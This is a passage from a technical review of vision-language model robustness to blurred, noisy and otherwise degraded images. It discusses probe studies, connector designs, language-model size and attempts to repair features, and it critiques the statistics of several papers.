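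This is about as clear as an exchange result can be, but it doesn't carry over to blur or fog. The attack used CLIP's internal values to find changes that would mislead LLaVA with CLIP in particular. Fog isn't designed to mislead a particular encoder, and FARE handles it much worse than CLIP does.

In the follow-up, the researchers also tried to fix the problem by freezing the encoder and training the connector and language model on attacked images. The table shows the average percentage accuracy on four sets of questions.

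| Encoder | Training of connector and language model | Clean images | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Ordinary | 54.5 | 0 |
| CLIP | On attacked images | 36.5 | About 0 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Ordinary | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | On attacked images | 49.4 | 30.2 |

The extra training raised the score under attack by 4.3 points with AdvXLCLIP-L, but with CLIP it gave no improvement under attack and lowered the score on clean images by 18 points. These measurements show the interaction illustrated earlier with invented numbers. Malik and colleagues conclude that the language side can learn to cope with attacked images only if the encoder's features are already robust. Ordinary blur is much gentler than an attack designed to disrupt the encoder's features, so a language model might adapt to blurred features even from CLIP, but these results don't show whether it can.

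### Connectors

Two designs of connector are common. LLaVA uses a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that converts the vector for each patch separately. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use the Q-Former, a small transformer with a fixed set of 32 learned queries. Each query gathers information from all the patches, so the language model receives 32 image tokens however many patches there are. In principle, the Q-Former could average out noise that affects patches differently, or it could discard a faint detail that a larger set of tokens would keep.

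Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, compared the two designs on photos of common objects with seven corruptions: four kinds of noise, two of blur, and snow. They trained linear probes to name the main object from the features before and after the connector. The table shows how many points the probes' accuracy fell from clean to degraded photos.

| | Connector | Before the connector | After the connector | Difference |
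|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | MLP | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | MLP | 7.6 | 8.4 | 0.8 |

Before the connector, the loss was already much smaller in BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP than in the two LLaVA models. This suggests that the Q-Former is not what makes their features more stable after the connector, although Chandhok and colleagues credit it. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a larger encoder, ViT-G/14, while the LLaVA models use CLIP's ViT-L/14. The connectors added between 0 and 0.8 points to the loss, with no consistent difference between the designs.

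These four models therefore can't show which connector is better for degraded images. Testing that would require training both kinds of connector on the same data, with the same frozen encoder and the same language model, and comparing the losses. It would also help to merge the MLP version's tokens down to 32. Otherwise the comparison would partly reflect the number of tokens, which matters for small details with either connector.

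### Bigger language models, clear photos

LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, comes with language models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters and the same type of encoder. Chandhok and colleagues gave all three versions photos of 15 dog breeds and asked them to pick the right breed from a list. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of the models' answers and of a probe on the encoder's features.

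| Language model | Written answer | Probe on the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 31.0 | 90.4 |
| 13 billion | 36.9 | 90.5 |
| 34 billion | 49.4 | 91.0 |

The answers improved by 18.4 points, while the probe's accuracy barely changed. The gain must therefore come from somewhere after the encoder, most likely the language model. Even the largest language model named the right breed only about half the time, though a simple classifier could identify it from the same features nine times out of ten. On common objects, accuracy rose from 94.1% with the smallest model to 97.0% with the largest.

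The three versions differ in more than size, because the largest uses a language model from another family rather than a bigger Vicuna. A larger language model also doesn't always help. When InstructBLIP's grew from 7 to 13 billion parameters, accuracy on dog breeds rose from 12.0% to 26.8%, but accuracy on common objects fell from 70.0% to 66.0%. Chandhok and colleagues suspect that training data matters more than size, since only 0.17% of the examples used to fine-tune LLaVA concern dog breeds.

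The experiment shows that a better language model can extract more from good features, but all of these photos were clean, so it doesn't test whether a better model would also compensate for bad features, as people sometimes infer. It might, but the larger model's 18-point lead could equally stay the same on blurred photos, or shrink if telling a beagle from a basset hound depends on details that blur removes first.

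The LLaVA-NeXT family would be well suited to testing whether the vision encoder or the language model causes failures on degraded images. Chandhok and colleagues had the degraded photos, but they tested only the 7-billion-parameter version on them.

### Preference training and smaller models

Preference training adjusts a model towards answers that people or automatic judges prefer. Exchanging a model for its preference-trained version is attractive because the two are otherwise nearly the same. Of the four pairs that Mireku and colleagues tested, only the InternVL2.5-2B pair is properly matched. In two of the others, the "before" model was a Gemma model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and one of these read text in clean photos correctly only 2% of the time.

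For InternVL2.5-2B, the researchers divided the trained model's errors on degraded images by the original model's errors. The average over four tests was 1.10, and they conclude that preference training made the model more sensitive to corruption on balance. But this ratio includes errors that the model would have made on clean images too. The clean accuracies in the paper make it possible to calculate the same ratio without any degradation:

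| Test | Error ratio, clean | Error ratio, degraded |
|---|---|---|
| GQA | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| VQAv2 | 1.25 | 1.15 |
| TextVQA | 1.06 | 1.01 |
| MMBench | 1.14 | 1.42 |
| Mean | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The preference-trained model was slightly worse before degradation, and the average gap stayed about the same afterward, though it narrowed on three of the four tests. These results are not good evidence that preference training made the model more or less robust.

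These results couldn't show a small change anyway, because the clean scores for this pair come from only 50 images per test. In a breakdown of the GQA results by severity, all 24 accuracies are multiples of 10%, which suggests that each was measured on only 10 images. The original model's accuracy in that breakdown rises from 20% to 50% as the blur gets worse, which is consistent with noise in a small sample. The paper also says only that the paired models share an encoder architecture, so the training may have changed the encoder's weights as well as the language model's.

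*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) found the same loss from blur in a small model and a much larger one. It compared SmolVLM2-500M, whose half a billion parameters may be all a phone has room for, with a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to 4 bits per parameter. On 100 images where both models had answered correctly, each still got 97 right after a moderate blur was applied. One might expect the small model to lose more because it has less knowledge to fall back on, and the test could have missed a fairly large difference, since the 95% confidence interval for each loss runs from 0 to 7 points.

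Erol also ran two uncompressed Qwen models on the same 100 images. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 97% with and without blur, while the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 81% to 77%. As Erol says, this is consistent with a larger language model reconstructing meaning from degraded tokens, but the evidence is a net change of four images. The two models' encoders may also differ, since Alibaba trains the encoder together with the language model.

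Erol also concludes that compression makes a model more sensitive to blur, but the way he selected images is a simpler explanation for his result. The compressed and uncompressed 7-billion-parameter models both scored 97% on the blurred images and differed only on the clean ones. The compressed model scored 100% on those because Erol had selected images that it got right, so its score could only stay the same or fall when the images were blurred. Selecting the images without looking at any model's answers would avoid this problem, as would selecting them with one set of questions and measuring the loss with another.

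### The missing grid

None of these experiments tests several encoders with each of several language models on ordinary degraded images. Malik and colleagues came closest in the 2026 follow-up, where they put CLIP, FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L into a second assistant, OpenFlamingo, whose language model is MPT-7B instead of Vicuna. AdvXLCLIP-L again did best, so its advantage doesn't depend on one language model. But the test combined clean images with adversarial ones, and OpenFlamingo also connects the encoder to the language model differently.

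A fuller experiment could use three encoders and three language models, which makes nine assistants. All nine would have the same image size, number of image tokens, type of connector and training data, and the encoders would stay frozen. Each assistant would answer the same questions about clean photos, about degraded versions of those photos, and with no photo at all. Let $L_{ij}$ be the accuracy that degradation costs the assistant with encoder $i$ and language model $j$. For any two encoders and two language models, the interaction is

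$$(L_{11}-L_{12})-(L_{21}-L_{22}).$$

Suppose blur lowers the score by 15 points with the first encoder and 5 with the second, whichever language model is attached. The interaction is then zero, and the 10-point difference is due to the encoder. Now suppose a stronger language model reduces the drop with the first encoder from 15 to 8 points but leaves the drop with the second at 5. The interaction is then 7 points, and the stronger language model is compensating for damage that the second encoder mostly avoids. Blind baselines would show whether it does so by using the degraded features or just by guessing better.

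The experiment would need far more images than the small studies used. If blur changes whether one answer in ten is correct, the standard error of a single loss is about 3.2 points with 100 questions and 0.7 points with 2,000. An interaction combines four losses, so its standard error is roughly twice as large if their errors are independent. An interaction of 3 points would be just large enough to distinguish from chance with 2,000 questions, while even 12 points might not be enough with 100. The researchers would also have to train each assistant more than once, because training runs with the same parts can give somewhat different results.

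It would help to build each of the nine assistants in two versions, one with the language model frozen and one with it fine-tuned on the encoder's features. If a language model handled blur better only after fine-tuning, the original features must have contained information that it had not yet learned to use.

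## Measuring what the encoder's features still contain

To test whether the features of blurred photos still contain the answer, a researcher can run the existing encoder on a few thousand such photos, save the features and train a probe to predict the answer from them. The encoder stays frozen, so the probe can only use information already in the features.

### Training a probe

The usual choice is a linear probe. Given a feature vector $h$, it computes a score for each possible answer $k$ and picks the answer with the highest score:

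$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_k\,(w_k\cdot h+b_k).$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_k$ and offsets $b_k$ so that the right answers tend to score highest on a set of labelled photos. Each score is a weighted sum of the features, so the probe does very little processing of its own. If it does well on new photos, the features must already separate the answers in a simple way.

Chandhok and colleagues trained their probes to name the main object in photos from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday scenes, choosing from 15 options such as "bus", "cow" and "chair". They used 2,100 photos for training and 2,100 others for testing. With CLIP's 1,024 features, such a probe has 15,375 parameters, or about seven for each training photo. It could memorise many of the training labels, so only its accuracy on the test photos is informative.

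As a control, they also trained probes on shuffled labels, so that a photo of a bus might be labelled "cow". Features can't predict random labels, so a probe that did well on them would mean the test was faulty. On LLaVA-NeXT's encoder, the probe scored 97.3% with the real labels and 10.4% with shuffled ones, not far above the 6.7% expected from guessing.

The shuffled-label control is necessary but weak for photos. Hewitt and Liang, who introduced control tasks for text in 2019, gave each word a random label and kept it the same in training and testing, so a probe that could memorise words would score well on the control too. Test photos are all new, so even a probe that could memorise every training photo would score close to chance on shuffled labels.

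Shuffling also doesn't detect shortcuts. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, trained probes on diagrams of lettered shapes joined by arrows. In early tests, some probes were almost perfect because they used whatever colour appeared in a patch, without identifying the shape in question. They fixed this by adding diagrams in which that shape was missing and the correct output was "absent". Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, trained probes to locate points on a chart with 64 possible positions. To guard against shortcuts, they tested the probes only on 16 positions left out of training.

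### What an average leaves out

LLaVA-1.5's encoder produces 576 feature vectors for each photo, but the probe above takes only one, so Chandhok and colleagues averaged all the vectors into a single pooled feature. Averaging works well for naming a large object but can hide a small detail.

Suppose a digit on a shirt shifts one feature in a single token by an amount $s$, and that feature also varies randomly in every token with standard deviation $\sigma$. In the average of 576 tokens, the shift is only $s/576$, while the random variation shrinks to $\sigma/\sqrt{576}=\sigma/24$. The ratio of signal to noise is then

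$$\frac{s/576}{\sigma/24}=\frac{1}{24}\cdot\frac{s}{\sigma},$$

which is 24 times worse than in the token itself. If the same shift appears in all 576 tokens, as it might for a cow that fills the photo, averaging makes the ratio 24 times better. Real tokens don't vary independently, so the exact factor will differ, but a probe on the average can clearly miss a digit that a language model could still find, because the language model receives every token separately.

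Yoshida and colleagues saw this difference in Qwen3-VL-8B when they probed each patch on its own. They could read a node's colour or shape mainly from patches near it, but they could read the number of arrows in the diagram from almost every patch, including empty background. Averaging the patches would preserve information like the arrow count much better than information about a single node.

A probe can also keep track of where each patch is in the picture. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a grid of coloured squares and asked them to write the colour of every square as a number, a task for which features averaged over the whole picture would be almost useless. They also trained a probe to do the same from the frozen encoder's output, using a small convolutional network that combines each patch's features with those of its neighbours. With three colours and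 a 12 by 12 grid, Qwen3-VL-8B's written answers were right for 35.0% of squares, when guessing would get 33%. The probe was right for every square even on a 32 by 32 grid.

### The argument over clean images

Researchers disagreed about whether the encoder or the language model was at fault before they studied degraded images. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collected pairs of images that CLIP encodes similarly but that differ visibly, for instance in the number or orientation of objects. Assistants often answered questions about these differences wrongly, and the paper attributed the errors to the encoder. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that encoders' features supported tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images, but that complete assistants often failed at them.

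Both can be right, because the answer depends on the task. Chandhok and colleagues found that a probe on LLaVA-1.5's encoder could count one to four objects with 93.0% accuracy, while the model's written answers reached 81.0%. But when asked whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, the same kind of probe was right only about half the time, and the written answers were more accurate. Pooling may explain part of the probe's weak result, since averaging preserves location poorly.

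The chart study by Tartaglini and colleagues supports Fu's position. Llama 3.2 11B listed the coordinates of points correctly 91% of the time on the simplest charts but 20% on crowded ones. Probes recovered the positions from its encoder's features with 100% accuracy. When the researchers gave the model the correct coordinates, its answers to most of the basic questions improved substantially, so poor arithmetic was not the main problem.

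However, these comparisons favour the probe, because it trains on labelled examples of the task being tested, while the assistant has only a written instruction. When Tartaglini and colleagues also fine-tuned the assistants on 100,000 examples, Llama 3.2's accuracy on their benchmark rose from 54.2% to 77.7%, which closed a large part of the gap. In the grid task, the assistant also has to write 144 numbers in order.

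Training a multimodal assistant can also change its vision encoder. Zhang and colleagues could recover only 75.4% of the squares in a 32 by 32 grid from the original SigLIP-2 encoder's features, but 100% after Alibaba had trained the encoder as part of Qwen3-VL-8B. This training had therefore improved the features far beyond what the assistant could use in its written answers.

Some claims that information is readable but unused are much weaker. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the direction of an arrow correctly 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and Yoshida and colleagues count the direction as readable from the model's internal values. But probes on the encoder barely exceeded chance, and each layer's score comes from its best patch. With 200 diagrams per test set, the standard error of one patch's accuracy is about 3.5 points, so the best of many patches could easily beat 50% by luck.

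### A bound on unused evidence

Veikherman and colleagues tried to measure what share of errors in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B occur even though the model has the evidence. They asked about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 ordinary photos. Their probe applied the language model's output step, which scores every possible next word, to the image tokens at every layer. If "red" ranked above other colours for the tokens covering a traffic light, this counted towards evidence for "red". A logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier, combined the results from all layers, and a second probe checked for evidence of the traffic light itself.

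By this measure, 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's were utilisation failures. The probe makes mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived limits on the true share, $\mu$. They applied the probe to two altered versions of each photo, one with the object partly obscured by noise and one with everything around the object blurred to make it stand out. Let $d$ be the share of errors in which the probe detects evidence in the original photo, $n_-$ the share in which it detects none after the object is weakened, and $d_+$ the share in which it detects evidence after the object is highlighted. The theorem is

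$$1-\frac{1-d}{n_-}\ \le\ \mu\ \le\ \frac{d}{d_+}.$$

This approach assumes that when the original photo's representations lack the evidence, the probe reports none at least as often as it does for the weakened photos. It also assumes that when those representations contain the evidence, the probe detects it at least as often as it does for the highlighted photos.

Suppose the probe detects evidence in 700 of 1,000 errors and finds none in the other 300. In tests, it finds no evidence in 80% of cases when the object is blurred, and it detects evidence in 90% when the object is highlighted. If it also finds nothing in at least 80% of the errors that truly lack evidence, at most $300/0.8=375$ errors lack it, so at least 625 are utilisation failures. If it detects evidence in at least 90% of the errors that have it, at most $700/0.9\approx778$ are utilisation failures. Under both assumptions,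 the true share of utilisation failures is between 0.625 and 0.778.

With the real data, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. These would be strong results if the assumption held, but it could plausibly fail. The tokens for a banana may rank "yellow" highly because they represent a banana, even if its colour is barely visible. The probe would then detect evidence that isn't there. Covering the banana with noise hides the object's identity as well as its colour, so the probe would look more reliable on the noisy photos than it is on the originals.

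The bound is sensitive to how often the probe correctly reports that evidence is missing. In the invented example, suppose it does so in only 40% of the cases that lack evidence, and never misses evidence that is present. The 300 cases where it detects no evidence would then correspond to $300/0.4=750$ errors without evidence. Only 25% of errors would be utilisation failures, below the supposed minimum of 62.5%.

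Some of the errors may come from the labels rather than from the encoder or the language model. To simplify the labels, Veikherman and colleagues counted beige as white and octagonal as triangular. A model that sensibly calls an octagonal sign "round", the closest of the five available shapes, would be marked wrong.

They also tested the diagnosis by making the language model give more weight to the object's image tokens. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had detected evidence and 12% of those in which it had not. The difference supports their interpretation, since extra attention should help more when the tokens contain useful evidence. But the intervention left about three quarters of the supposed utilisation failures uncorrected. Unless the probe was often wrong about the evidence, the model must have had another difficulty besides finding the right part of the picture.

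As noise on the object increased from 0% to 90%, LLaVA's error rate rose from 39.2% to 74.7%. Among the photos that LLaVA had got wrong when they were clean, the share with detectable evidence fell from 86.5% to 10.4%. So the large share of utilisation failures on clean photos doesn't hold for badly degraded ones. These detection figures leave out the photos that LLaVA answered correctly until noise was added, which are the most relevant for explaining why noise causes errors. The probe also reads image tokens inside the language model, so it can't show whether the evidence disappeared in the encoder, the connector or the language model's own layers.

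### Naming objects through noise, blur and snow

Chandhok and colleagues tested probes and written answers on the same kind of degraded photo. They applied their seven corruptions to the Pascal VOC photos and averaged the results. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean photos, then on degraded ones.

| | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the connector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 38.0 → 38.2 |
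| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 |

In all four models, degrading the images lowered the accuracy of the written answers less than that of the probes. Chandhok and colleagues think this is because much of the visual information never reaches the answer, so damaging it can't make the answer worse. If they are right, the smaller drop doesn't show that the language model repairs the damage.

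That explanation is convincing for BLIP-2, which named the object correctly in only 38% of clean photos, although a probe could do so in 98%. BLIP-2 was not trained to follow instructions. Most of its errors probably had little to do with image quality, and blurring the photo could hardly make those answers worse.

LLaVA-NeXT is a better test because its written answers on clean photos were only 3.2 points behind the encoder probe, which left little unused information to protect them from degradation. If Chandhok and colleagues are right, degradation should hurt its answers almost as much as it hurts the probe, and it did. The answers lost 6.8 points and the probe lost 7.6. LLaVA-NeXT used the most information of the four models and was also the least robust.

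Their explanation works less well for LLaVA-1.5. Its language model named the right object 8.7% of the time without any photo. Adding the photo raised the accuracy of the written answers by 81.5 points, about 93% of the 88.1 points it added for the probe. The written answers lost 2.8 points, but if unused information were the whole explanation, they should have lost about 5.6, or 93% of the probe's 6.0-point loss.

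The results for each corruption suggest another reason. The next table shows how many points accuracy fell for the encoder probe and for the written answer.

| | LLaVA-1.5, probe | LLaVA-1.5, answer | LLaVA-NeXT, probe | LLaVA-NeXT, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 1.2 | −1.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Motion blur | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Defocus blur | 5.8 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| Uniform noise | 6.3 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 6.9 |
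| Shot noise | 7.3 | 3.9 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 8.8 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Impulse noise | 9.0 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 9.1 |

The accuracy of LLaVA-1.5's answers fell by 2.0 to 4.3 points less than the probe's, whether the damage was mild or harsh. Snow raised the answers' accuracy by 1.4 points. If the answers depended on only half of the information, they would lose about half as much as the probe under every corruption, so the gap would be tiny for snow and large for impulse noise. Since the gap did not follow this pattern, part of LLaVA-1.5's apparent robustness may come from an unusually low score on clean photos. Apart from that, its answers get worse nearly as fast as its features do.

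The same numbers give a minimum for the share of utilisation failures, if the probe and the model saw the same test photos. LLaVA-1.5 was wrong about 9.8% of clean photos, while the encoder probe was wrong about only 3.2%. So for at least 6.6% of all clean photos, the probe was right and the model was wrong, which accounts for 67% of the model's errors. On degraded photos, the model was wrong 12.6% of the time and the probe 9.2%, so the minimum falls to 27%. For LLaVA-NeXT, it falls from 54% to 19%. The true shares could be much higher, since the probe and the model may fail on different photos. These figures prove that most errors on clean photos occurred despite readable features, but they don't prove this for degraded photos.

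### Clean or degraded training photos

A probe's accuracy can fall on degraded photos even if the features have lost no information. Suppose one feature averages −1 for photos of badminton and +1 for photos of tennis, and a probe trained on clear photos puts the boundary at 0. Fog then adds 1.5 to the feature in every photo, so badminton averages 0.5 and tennis 2.5. The probe labels most of the badminton photos "tennis". A probe trained on foggy photos would put the boundary at 1.5 and separate the two sports as well as before.

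It therefore matters whether Chandhok and colleagues trained their probes on clean or degraded photos, but they report only that they trained on one set of photos and tested on another. If the training photos were clean, the 6.0 points that LLaVA-1.5's encoder probe lost reflect both information that disappeared and information that moved to where the probe could not use it. If the training photos had the same degradations as the test photos, the loss is a better measure of what disappeared, at least for a linear probe and on average. The paper also doesn't give the severity of the corruptions, which makes the losses hard to compare with those in other studies.

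It would be useful to train one probe on clean photos and another on degraded photos. When the features change, the first faces a problem similar to that of LLaVA's language model, which learned mainly from ordinary photos. The second gives a better idea of what the language model could achieve if it adapted. If the first scored 85% on foggy photos and the second 95%, retraining the language model might recover many of the lost answers without changing the encoder. If both scored 85%, such a recovery would be less likely, although a probe that reads the tokens separately might still find more information.

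The task was also easy for a pooled feature, because naming the main object in a photo doesn't require reading small digits or seeing thin lines. Blur may destroy those details long before it makes the main object unrecognizable. The results are reasonable evidence that noise and blur damage the features used to name objects in four older models, but they don't show how much detail an encoder preserves from a blurred receipt.

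### Readable but not used

Even a perfect probe would not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Tartaglini and colleagues note that their probes may rely on features that the model ignores or uses for something else.

Zhang tried to test whether a correct answer in a model's middle layers drives its final answer, using yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photo. In 68–91% of the errors made by LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, depending on the model, the correct answer was the top choice in at least one middle layer. Zhang then used activation patching, replacing internal values from the failed runs with values saved when the model answered correctly about a different photo. Patching whole layers corrected none of 50 errors in LLaVA and none of 44 in Qwen. In InternVL3, the best combination of layer and position corrected one of 50. Zhang concludes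 that the readable answer in the middle layers does not drive the final one.

The conclusion may be true, but this experiment can't establish it because of how Zhang paired the photos. Suppose a photo contains a chair and the model wrongly answers "no". Zhang required the second photo to have the opposite correct answer, so it contains no chair, and the model correctly answers "no". Copying values from the second run therefore adds support for "no", the wrong answer the model had already given. We would expect almost no corrections even if the middle layers fully controlled the answer.

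Zhang chose opposite answers because, if both photos contained a chair, the patch could carry over a "yes" from the second photo without showing anything about the evidence in the first. But on questions with two possible answers, this precaution removes the effect that the experiment was meant to detect. A better test would use questions with many possible answers, or remove the readable signal from a run that had been correct and check whether the answer changed.

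Zhang also added the middle layer's prediction directly to LLaVA's final scores. This corrected 122 of the 142 errors in which the model had answered "no" and a middle layer favoured "yes", but none of the 51 in which the model had answered "yes". A middle layer that favoured "yes" for almost any photo would again explain the pattern.

Other interventions give clearer evidence that models use some of what probes can read. Yoshida and colleagues disrupted the internal values from which their probes read the diagrams best, and found that some kinds of information, but not all, contributed to the model's answers. Tartaglini and colleagues swapped encoder features between two charts that differed in the position of a point. At the encoder's first layer, swapping only the patches that showed the point always changed the answer to match the other chart, as expected, since this amounts to moving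 the point in the picture. In deeper layers, those patches had less influence on the answer, and swapping the whole layer worked better than swapping only the point's patches or only the others. The information had spread across patches, so the answer may also depend on patches other than those where a probe finds the point's position.

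## Why repaired features do not always bring back the answer

If fog shifts a feature by the same amount in every photo, a simple repair is to measure the average shift and subtract it. If this shift also causes an assistant's wrong answers, the repair should bring back the right answers without any retraining.

Repairing features works quite well for classifiers, programs that only name the object in a photo and usually decide from a single vector per image. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) subtracted the average vector of the degraded photos from each photo's final vector. This raised one classifier's accuracy under the 15 common corruptions from 55.6% to 59.2% after it had seen only 64 photos. Under heavy Gaussian noise, the cosine similarity between a photo's vector and that of its clean version was −0.44, where 1 means the same direction. Removing the average shift raised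 it to 0.51. *Architecture-Agnostic Test-Time Adaptation via Backprop-Free Embedding Alignment* (Ma, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) also matched the spread of the features and the correlations between them, layer by layer, and raised a similar classifier's accuracy from 55.5% to 64.5%.

Piórczyński and colleagues tried such repairs on the three small assistants that lose 8.1 to 12.3 points on heavily degraded RealWorldQA images. The repairs recovered very little of the loss.

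### Matching the clean statistics

Their main correction treats each feature separately. It needs the feature's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on clean photos and on degraded ones, and it replaces each degraded value $x$ with

$$T(x)=\mu_{\text{clean}}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma_{\text{degraded}}}\,(x-\mu_{\text{degraded}}).$$

Suppose a feature has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean photos, and fog lowers these to 1.2 and 0.25. A foggy value of 1.45 is one standard deviation above the foggy mean, so the correction turns it into 2.5, which is one standard deviation above the clean mean. Applying the correction to every foggy value restores the clean mean and standard deviation exactly.

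However, the formula contains no information about what this patch looked like before the fog. If the patch's clean value was 1.6, the correction has increased the feature's error from 0.15 to 0.9.

The formula is a standard way to turn one bell curve into another. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024) points out that when the two curves have the same spread, the formula just adds a constant, which is essentially the repair that Murphy and colleagues used.

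Piórczyński and colleagues applied the correction at several layers of the encoder and at the connector, with separate statistics for each position in the image. They updated the statistics for degraded images as photos arrived, as a deployed assistant would have to. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, accuracy rose by 0.8 points for InternVL3-2B and 1.6 for Ovis2-4B but fell by 1.7 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A gentler version, which applied stronger corrections to layers whose statistics had drifted further, raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.6 points on all three models, recovering 9–15% of the accuracy lost to the corruptions.

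Low contrast was an exception. The plain correction recovered 7.1 of the 10.2 points that InternVL3-2B lost and 9.4 of Ovis2-4B's 12.4, but only 0.7 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's 15.5. Lowering contrast changes the whole picture in much the same way, so a shared correction has a better chance of undoing it. The correction did not help on average with JPEG compression or pixelation, which disturb small areas differently.

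Correcting a single layer using statistics from the whole test set produced about the same gains as using statistics collected along the way, so poor estimates of the statistics don't explain the weak results.

### The scene probe recovers and the answers don't

The same formula did much better on a simpler task with the same photos. Piórczyński and colleagues averaged the connector's output over all the image tokens to get one pooled feature per photo, and used a clustering program to sort the 765 photos into five groups with similar pooled features. After looking at a few photos from each group, they named the groups residential street, open road, night drive, handheld photo and urban intersection. They then trained a linear probe on clean photos to predict the group.

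The probe was right on 94.5% of clean test photos, averaged over the three models. Degradation lowered this to 57.6%, compared with 30.4% for always choosing the largest group. Correcting the pooled features raised accuracy to 84.0%, with improvements in all 45 combinations of model and corruption.

For comparison, the researchers applied the same form of correction at the same point in the model, but to every image token, and let the language model answer the RealWorldQA questions. The table shows what percentage of the lost accuracy each correction recovered.

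| | Scene probe | RealWorldQA answers |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 78 | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 65 | 4 |
| Ovis2-4B | 72 | −1 |

The answer figures are all indistinguishable from zero, since the standard error is about half a point of accuracy and the losses are around ten points. With InternVL3-2B under Gaussian noise, the probe gained 41.3 points, while the answers gained 0.4.

The probe's recovery shows that most of its initial drop came from a shift in the pooled features, which still contained the scene type. The correction uses only statistics shared by all the photos, so it can't have added information about an individual one.

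### Damage that an average hides

Piórczyński and colleagues attribute the contrast to a difference in input. The probe receives one average per photo, while the language model receives every token, and degradation moves a photo's tokens in different directions. The following invented example shows how much this can matter. It tracks how far degradation has moved one feature in two photos with two tokens each.

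| | First token | Second token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo A | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| Photo B | −3 | +5 | +1 |

Subtracting 1 everywhere restores both averages exactly, so a probe that uses the averages would work as well as before. But every individual token is still off by 4.

To measure this in the real models, the researchers split the total squared shift into four parts that add up to it exactly. The global part is the movement shared by all tokens of all photos. The position-specific part is the extra movement shared across photos by tokens at the same place in the picture, and the photo-specific part is the extra movement shared by all tokens of one photo. The residual is whatever still varies from token to token within a photo. In the example, the squared shifts add up to 68, with 4 from the global part, 64 from the residual and zero from the other two.

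In all three models, the residual made up the large majority of the shift at every layer examined. The global part was modest in the first layers and almost vanished in deeper ones. A correction computed separately for each photo, but moving all its tokens by the same amount, could have removed only a little more of the shift. After averaging, however, the global part made up most of the shift at almost every layer.

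The directions of the shifts show the same reversal. In the deeper layers, token shifts from different photos were nearly perpendicular, so no single direction could undo many of them. The averaged shifts, however, pointed largely the same way.

This explains well why one shared correction can't return the tokens to their clean values. It predicts accuracy less reliably, because a small shift may do more harm than a large one. At an early layer, for example, the global part of the shift was sizable only for the three noise corruptions and low contrast, where it made up as much as 30% of the total. Yet the gentler correction changed accuracy under noise by less than two points on every model, and it raised accuracy by about three points on average under defocus blur, where the global part was small. Piórczyński and colleagues acknowledge that the shares limit only how much of the shift a correction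 can remove, not how much accuracy it can restore.

### Repairs that use the clean photo

A more flexible correction might do better than matching means and spreads. To test this, the researchers dropped the assumption that only degraded photos were available and trained a small neural network on pairs of tokens from the clean and degraded versions of the same patch. They used 500 photos for training and the other 265 for testing. At its best layer, the network recovered less than a quarter of the points each model had lost: 0.5 of 5.8 for InternVL3-2B, 3.3 of 15.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 2.5 of 10.7 for Ovis2-4B.

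A linear version trained on the same pairs lowered accuracy at most layers. The paper's explanation is that the linear version predicts the average clean token for a given degraded one. If a smudged patch might have shown a 3 or an 8, the average lies between the two and represents neither digit well.

An important limitation of both methods is that they processed each token separately. A blurred patch of a road sign may be impossible to restore alone but easy to restore with the rest of the sign in view. The failure therefore shows that a token's clean value usually can't be worked out from its degraded value alone. It doesn't show how well a network would do if it used all the tokens of a photo or learned from far more than 500 photos.

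The researchers also tested what a correction could achieve if it knew where each token belonged. For 200 RealWorldQA questions, they mixed each token's degraded value with its own clean value:

$$y(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,x_{\text{degraded}}+\alpha\,x_{\text{clean}}.$$

They did this in Qwen2.5-VL-3B under heavy Gaussian noise, at three encoder layers and at the connector. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$, so moving every token halfway to its clean value recovered about half the lost accuracy. Full recovery at $\alpha=1$ was guaranteed, because the rest of the model then receives the same input as it would from the clean photo, but accuracy did not have to rise steadily before that point. The steady rise suggests that a partial repair is useful if it moves each token towards its own clean value. It is also evidence against the idea that half-repaired features are too unusual for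 the language model to use, at least for this model and this kind of noise.

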